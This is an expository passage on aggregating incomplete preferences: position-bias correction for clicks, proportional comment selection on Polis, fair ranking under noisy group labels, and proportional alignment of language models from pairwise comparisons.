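Suppose a search engine displays two articles equally often, one in first place and the other in fourth. The article in first place gets 100 clicks and the other gets 50. If everyone looks at first place but only 43% look at fourth, the article in fourth would have received about 116 clicks (50/0.43) in first place, so it is probably the more relevant one.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, use this correction to train ranking models. They weight each click by 1/p, where p is the probability that a user examines the item's position. If a user would find an item relevant, there is a probability p that the user sees and clicks it, which adds 1/p to the weighted count. Otherwise the user adds nothing, so the expected contribution is p × 1/p = 1, whatever the position. In the library example, article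 c gets clicks in 20% of visits when it is in third place, and dividing by the discount of 0.5 recovers its relevance of 0.4. The method does not require data on whether users who did not click overlooked the item or rejected it.

Mistaken clicks do not necessarily put items in the wrong order. Suppose users who examine an item click on it with probability 0.9 if it is relevant to them and 0.1 if it is not. The corrected click rate of an item with relevance r is then 0.1 + 0.8r. This overstates the relevance of poor items, but it still rises with r, so the order is right given enough data. The order can be wrong if users click on irrelevant items more readily at the top of the list because they trust the search engine.

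To estimate the probabilities p, Joachims and colleagues ran a week-long experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with the result at a random position among the first 21. Comparing an article's click rate in first place with its click rate further down gives the ratio of attention between the two positions. The lowest estimate was about 12% of the attention at first place. A model trained on three weeks of corrected clicks then outperformed the engine's hand-tuned ranking in a live test.

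Large weights make the estimates unstable, since a single click in a position that 1% of users examine counts as 100 clicks. In simulations with little data, ignoring position bias worked better than correcting for it, although capping the weights improved the correction. With more data, the corrected model came close to the quality of one trained on complete relevance labels, while the uncorrected model hardly improved.

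Results from a large commercial search engine are less encouraging. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) used data from more than 1.2 billion search sessions released by the Chinese company Baidu. Correcting for position made click predictions more accurate but did not reliably improve rankings as experts judged them. The choice of training method and document features made a larger difference. One possible reason for the lack of reliable improvement is that experts and users want different things. If so, the experts are a different electorate, and a ranking could serve users better without experts scoring it higher.

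Weighting cannot recover clicks on an item that users never see, because the proof requires p to be above zero for every relevant item. It also cannot represent people who never use the system. Suppose users 4 and 5 abandon the library's search engine because it never shows them article c. The log would then contain only users 1 to 3, and even a perfect correction would estimate c's relevance as zero.

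The correction also recovers only the share of users who find each item relevant, which is not enough to guarantee justified representation (JR). Multiple clicks by the same person would provide more information, but only 13% of the sessions in Hager and colleagues' sample had two or more clicks.

### Eleven votes on 197 comments

Polis is an open-source platform where participants submit comments and vote on other people's. Governments use it to gather opinions, and a Polis discussion of ride-sharing in Taiwan contributed to new regulation there. Halpern and colleagues report that participants in this discussion submitted 197 comments, but each voted on only 10.57 of them on average.

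Polis lists the comments with the most support among the people who saw them, a method that shares the weakness of approval voting. To protect minorities, it also sorts participants into clusters with similar opinions and shows comments that distinguish each cluster. Halpern and colleagues point out that this procedure does not rigorously guarantee representation.

It is hard to tell from such sparse votes which comments the same people support. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 1,921 participants in this discussion. If each had voted on 11 comments at random, about 107 people would have voted on each comment, but only about five or six would have voted on both comments in a given pair. For most sets of three comments, nobody would have voted on all three.

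As explained in the previous section, JR can depend on this kind of information. Halpern and colleagues prove that if a platform decides in advance which comments each participant sees, the number of participants it needs can grow at least as fast as m¹¹, where m is the number of comments. At that rate, doubling the comments would require 2,048 times as many participants.

### Using earlier votes to choose the next questions

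The requirement falls sharply if the platform uses earlier votes to decide what later participants see. Halpern and colleagues' adaptive method looks for a committee of k comments when each participant can vote on t comments, with t greater than k:

1. Start with any k comments.
2. Show each new participant these k comments and t − k others, varying the others so that every comment gets votes.
3. Estimate how much each of the other comments would add to the average participant's score under proportional approval voting (PAV).
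4. If the best of them would add about 1/k or more, swap it for the selected comment whose loss costs least, and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

The earlier proof that PAV satisfies extended justified representation (EJR) also shows that a committee satisfies EJR if no comment outside it can improve its PAV score by 1/k per voter. To check this, the platform needs the same participants to vote on the current committee and one other comment at a time, not on every possible set of comments. With 197 comments, eight places and 20 votes per participant, 16 different lists, each containing the committee and up to 12 other comments, cover all the comments outside the committee.

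Both JR and EJR can thus still be achieved with partial votes. The number of participants required grows only slightly faster than the number of comments, but it grows much faster with the number of places, roughly as k⁶. For the 16 lists above, Halpern and colleagues' formula gives about 120 billion participants for 95% confidence. Even if groups had to be twice the usual size to have a claim, the formula would give about 120 million.

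Real discussions seem to need far fewer votes. Halpern and colleagues simulated their method on 13 Polis discussions, with missing votes filled in by prediction. Between 87 and 1,000 participants cast 20 votes each. In 83% of cases, a refined version that reuses old votes and shows promising comments more often met the standard that guarantees EJR. Approval voting met it in only 62% of cases, even with everyone's votes on every comment.

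Another test combined votes from two Reddit forums, one for general politics and one for conservatives. About a quarter of the voters approved of at most one of the ten comments chosen by approval voting. With complete votes, the PAV method reduced this share to less than a tenth. The adaptive version came close to this with 608 voters, although each voted on only 20 of the 2,135 comments.

Lindeboom and colleagues have a simpler goal, to give as many participants as possible at least one comment they approve of. To choose eight of 1,000 comments, they need about 433,000 single votes, the equivalent of 433 complete ballots. With that many votes, they achieve at least 54% of the best possible coverage with 95% probability. An efficient algorithm can guarantee 63% with complete votes. They can also impose quotas on groups of comments, but the proven requirement then rises to almost a trillion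 votes.

In tests on 18 Polis discussions and artificial data, showing each participant one list of 20 comments gave 85–95% of the coverage achieved with complete votes. When each vote also had a 10% chance of being wrong, the figure fell to 70–80%. Showing each participant about five lists brought it back to 85–95%.

Researchers have begun to apply the same approach to ranked ballots. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) extends Halpern and colleagues' model to choosing a single winner. *Query-Based Committee Selection* (Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon, 2026) compares ways to approximate a committee chosen by the Borda count. Asking voters to split the candidates into a better and a worse group, then to split those groups again, gave the best results for the effort required.

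Adaptive questioning has practical drawbacks. The platform must control which comments each person sees, and early participants influence what later ones vote on. Comments submitted late may get too few votes for any guarantee to cover them, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a submission deadline.

### What holds whatever the missing votes are

Statistical guarantees allow a small chance of error. A stricter approach is to find what is true under every completion, meaning every way of filling in the missing votes. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (Imber, Israel and colleagues, 2021) divides each voter's items into approved, disapproved and unknown. This avoids treating an item the voter has never seen as rejected.

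For JR, the worst completion is easy to find. For an item c outside the committee, it is the one where every voter who could approve c and nothing in the committee does so. These are the voters who approve c or have not voted on it, excluding anyone known to approve a committee member. If there are fewer than n/k of them for every such item, the committee satisfies JR whatever the missing votes are. If there are at least n/k for some item, that item's worst completion violates JR.

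This test is much too strict for a discussion like the one in Taiwan. If participants vote on 11 random comments out of 197, about 59% of them won't have voted on a given comment or any of the eight selected ones. JR with eight places protects groups of 12.5%, so no committee could pass. The test is more useful when ballots have few gaps, such as when members of a hiring panel have judged most of the applicants.

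Imber and colleagues also study whether a given committee could still win under a particular rule. If nothing is known about the unknown items, this is easy to decide for approval voting but NP-complete for the Chamberlin–Courant rule, even for some fixed committee size. The reverse holds if each voter has ranked the unknown items and will approve all those above some cut-off, so more information about voters can make the computation harder.

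### Quotas with wrong labels

Quotas depend on group labels instead of votes. These labels are subject to the legal limits and inference errors mentioned earlier, and *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022) points out that people may also misreport their own group.

Suppose a page of ten results must include five items from a minority group. A classifier is wrong about 40% of the items it labels as minority and 10% of those it labels as majority. A page with five items of each label appears to meet the quota, but on average it would contain only 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1 = 3.5 minority items. An auditor who relies on the same labels would not notice the shortfall. Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, describe counting predicted labels as a way to measure fairness when the true labels are unknown.

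Mehrotra and Vishnoi instead apply the quota to the expected number of items from the group, which they get by adding up each item's probability of belonging to it. In the example, the page would need eight items labelled as minority, because 8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 = 5.

The actual number will still vary around its expected value. If every item is equally likely to belong to either of two groups, the number from one group in the first k places has a standard deviation of √k/2. That is 1/√k of the k/2 places each group should get, or 32% for ten places and 10% for a hundred. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that no method can do much better than this without more information about the labels. They loosen the quota by a similar margin at each position because a strict limit on expected numbers can exclude every useful ranking.

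In simulations with the error rates above, Mehrotra and Vishnoi measured how evenly rankings represented the two groups, with 1 as the best possible score. Three existing algorithms that used each item's most likely label scored at most 0.68 with strict quotas, worse than the 0.75 for sorting by relevance with no quota. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's method scored about 0.81 and kept at least 98% of the relevance.

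Quotas can help even when some labels are wrong. In a test on chess players, with gender and race inferred from names, every method with quotas did better than no quota. The new method scored 0.67, compared with about 0.61 for the three existing algorithms, even though the inferred probabilities were poor. Only 31% of the players whom the tools rated more than 75% likely to be non-white men actually were.

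*Fairness in Ranking* (2024) suggests adding random noise to the ranking when there is no information about the relevant attribute. Its experiments tested whether rankings made fair by age and sex were also fair by housing status. Noise can make such rankings more balanced, but it cannot guarantee any particular group a share.

### Answers missing from the ballot

Developers of language models collect preferences by showing annotators several answers to the same prompt and asking which is best. In voting terms, the answers are the candidates, and usually a language model has written all of them.

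*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such answers are varied enough. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. One was a model's default answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to reflect different values. Most prompts contrasted secular with traditional values, or self-expression with economic and physical security.

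People's choices varied widely within every country. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Nearly all of the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of the human preferences.

If all the answers express similar values, annotators cannot show that they would have preferred something else. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some users want an answer that affirms their faith, while others want a secular one. If all four answers are secular, both kinds of annotator must choose a secular answer. Adding annotators would not help, just as more clicks provide no information about an item that is never shown.

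The models could write other kinds of answer, but they rarely did so by default. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write all four together and make them represent diverse values, this rose to 60%. The share of cases with at least one answer that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%.

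They then tested whether training could teach a model to favour each kind of value. A language model served as the annotator, always choosing the answer closest to the target value. Models trained on independently written answers did little better than the originals, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models trained on varied answers from a single model won about 70–90% of comparisons with the originals. This shows that models can learn such preferences from varied answers, but the experiment did not test whether people liked the resulting models.

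The Community Alignment dataset, which the same researchers collected with this method, is larger and more varied than two well-known earlier datasets:

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

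When several annotators judge the same prompt, researchers can apply voting rules to their choices. But ten annotators are few, since a random sample of ten people will miss a view held by 10% of the population 35% of the time. The annotators were not a random sample either, because Zhang and colleagues hired them through a data-labelling platform. A subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but the survey samples also matched each country's population by education and region.

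### Group shares from pairwise comparisons

Even with representative annotators, the usual training methods can ignore minorities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates one score for each answer from pairwise comparisons, then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that, without further restrictions, this amounts to choosing the answer with the highest Borda score. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the model always gives that one.

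Kim and colleagues want the model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. Random dictatorship would do this exactly, but it requires people's first choices, which pairwise comparisons may not reveal. Suppose half of the annotators rank three answers x, y, z and the other half rank them z, y, x. Every comparison is then tied. Every comparison would also be tied if half ranked them y, x, z and the other half z, x, y, but then half of the annotators would rank y first and none would rank x first.

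Comparisons do limit how large each group can be. Everyone who ranks an answer first also prefers it to its strongest rival. The share of people who rank answer i first therefore cannot exceed

u(i) = the smallest share of people who prefer i to any one other answer.

Kim and colleagues' method, population-proportional alignment, gives each answer a probability of u(i) divided by the sum of all these limits.

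Suppose a chatbot must decide which Armstrong to write about. Half of its users rank Neil first, then Lance, then Louis. Another 30% rank Lance, Louis, Neil, and the remaining 20% rank Louis, Lance, Neil. In pairwise comparisons, Neil ties with each of the others, and 80% prefer Lance to Louis.

| Answer | First choice of | Limit u | Proportional method | Highest Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
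| Neil | 50% | 50% | 41.7% | never |
| Lance | 30% | 50% | 41.7% | always |
| Louis | 20% | 20% | 16.7% | never |

The limits add up to 1.2, so every answer gets at least 1/1.2, or 83%, of its proportional share. The developers can calculate this guarantee without knowing anyone's first choice. As with lotteries over rankings, the result is proportional over many conversations, but each user sees only one answer.

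Kim and colleagues prove that their method satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: an answer does not become less likely when people rank it higher.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the method favours the preferred one.
- Population-proportional alignment: each answer's probability is at least some positive fraction α of the share of people who rank it first, where α depends on their rankings.
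- Population-bounded manipulability: a group with share w cannot raise its favourite answer's probability above (w + 1)/2 by misreporting its preferences.

A group of 20% could therefore never push its favourite above 60%. RLHF satisfies the first two axioms but not the other two. The proportionality guarantee can be weak, however. Kim and colleagues show that with M possible answers, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all populations.

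Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. Many voting theorists think an answer should always win if a majority prefers it to each alternative, but a method that follows this rule gives minorities nothing. Kim and colleagues add a parameter that gradually shifts the method from proportional shares to majority rule.

The proportional method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, using 100,000 sampled comparisons. It gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, while RLHF gave the least favoured film none. But people preferred the proportional method's choice to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's choice.

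The evidence from language models is weaker. In a test with a small model and artificial annotators who had favourite colours, the least favoured colour got 9% of its share, compared with almost nothing under a common alternative to RLHF. In a test of answer styles, the figures were 50% and 38%. A language model both supplied the comparisons for that second test and classified the results, so classification errors may have affected both figures.

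The method also takes its shares from the annotators, who may not be representative of users. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want a spiritual answer about grief and half want a secular one, but 80% of the annotators prefer the secular answer. The chatbot will then give the spiritual answer only 20% of the time. Developers can correct this with weights, as they can for clicks, by counting each member of the group with fewer annotators as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 people and each of the others as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. This requires knowing which group each annotator belongs to and what share of users each group makes up, and it cannot help a group with no annotators.
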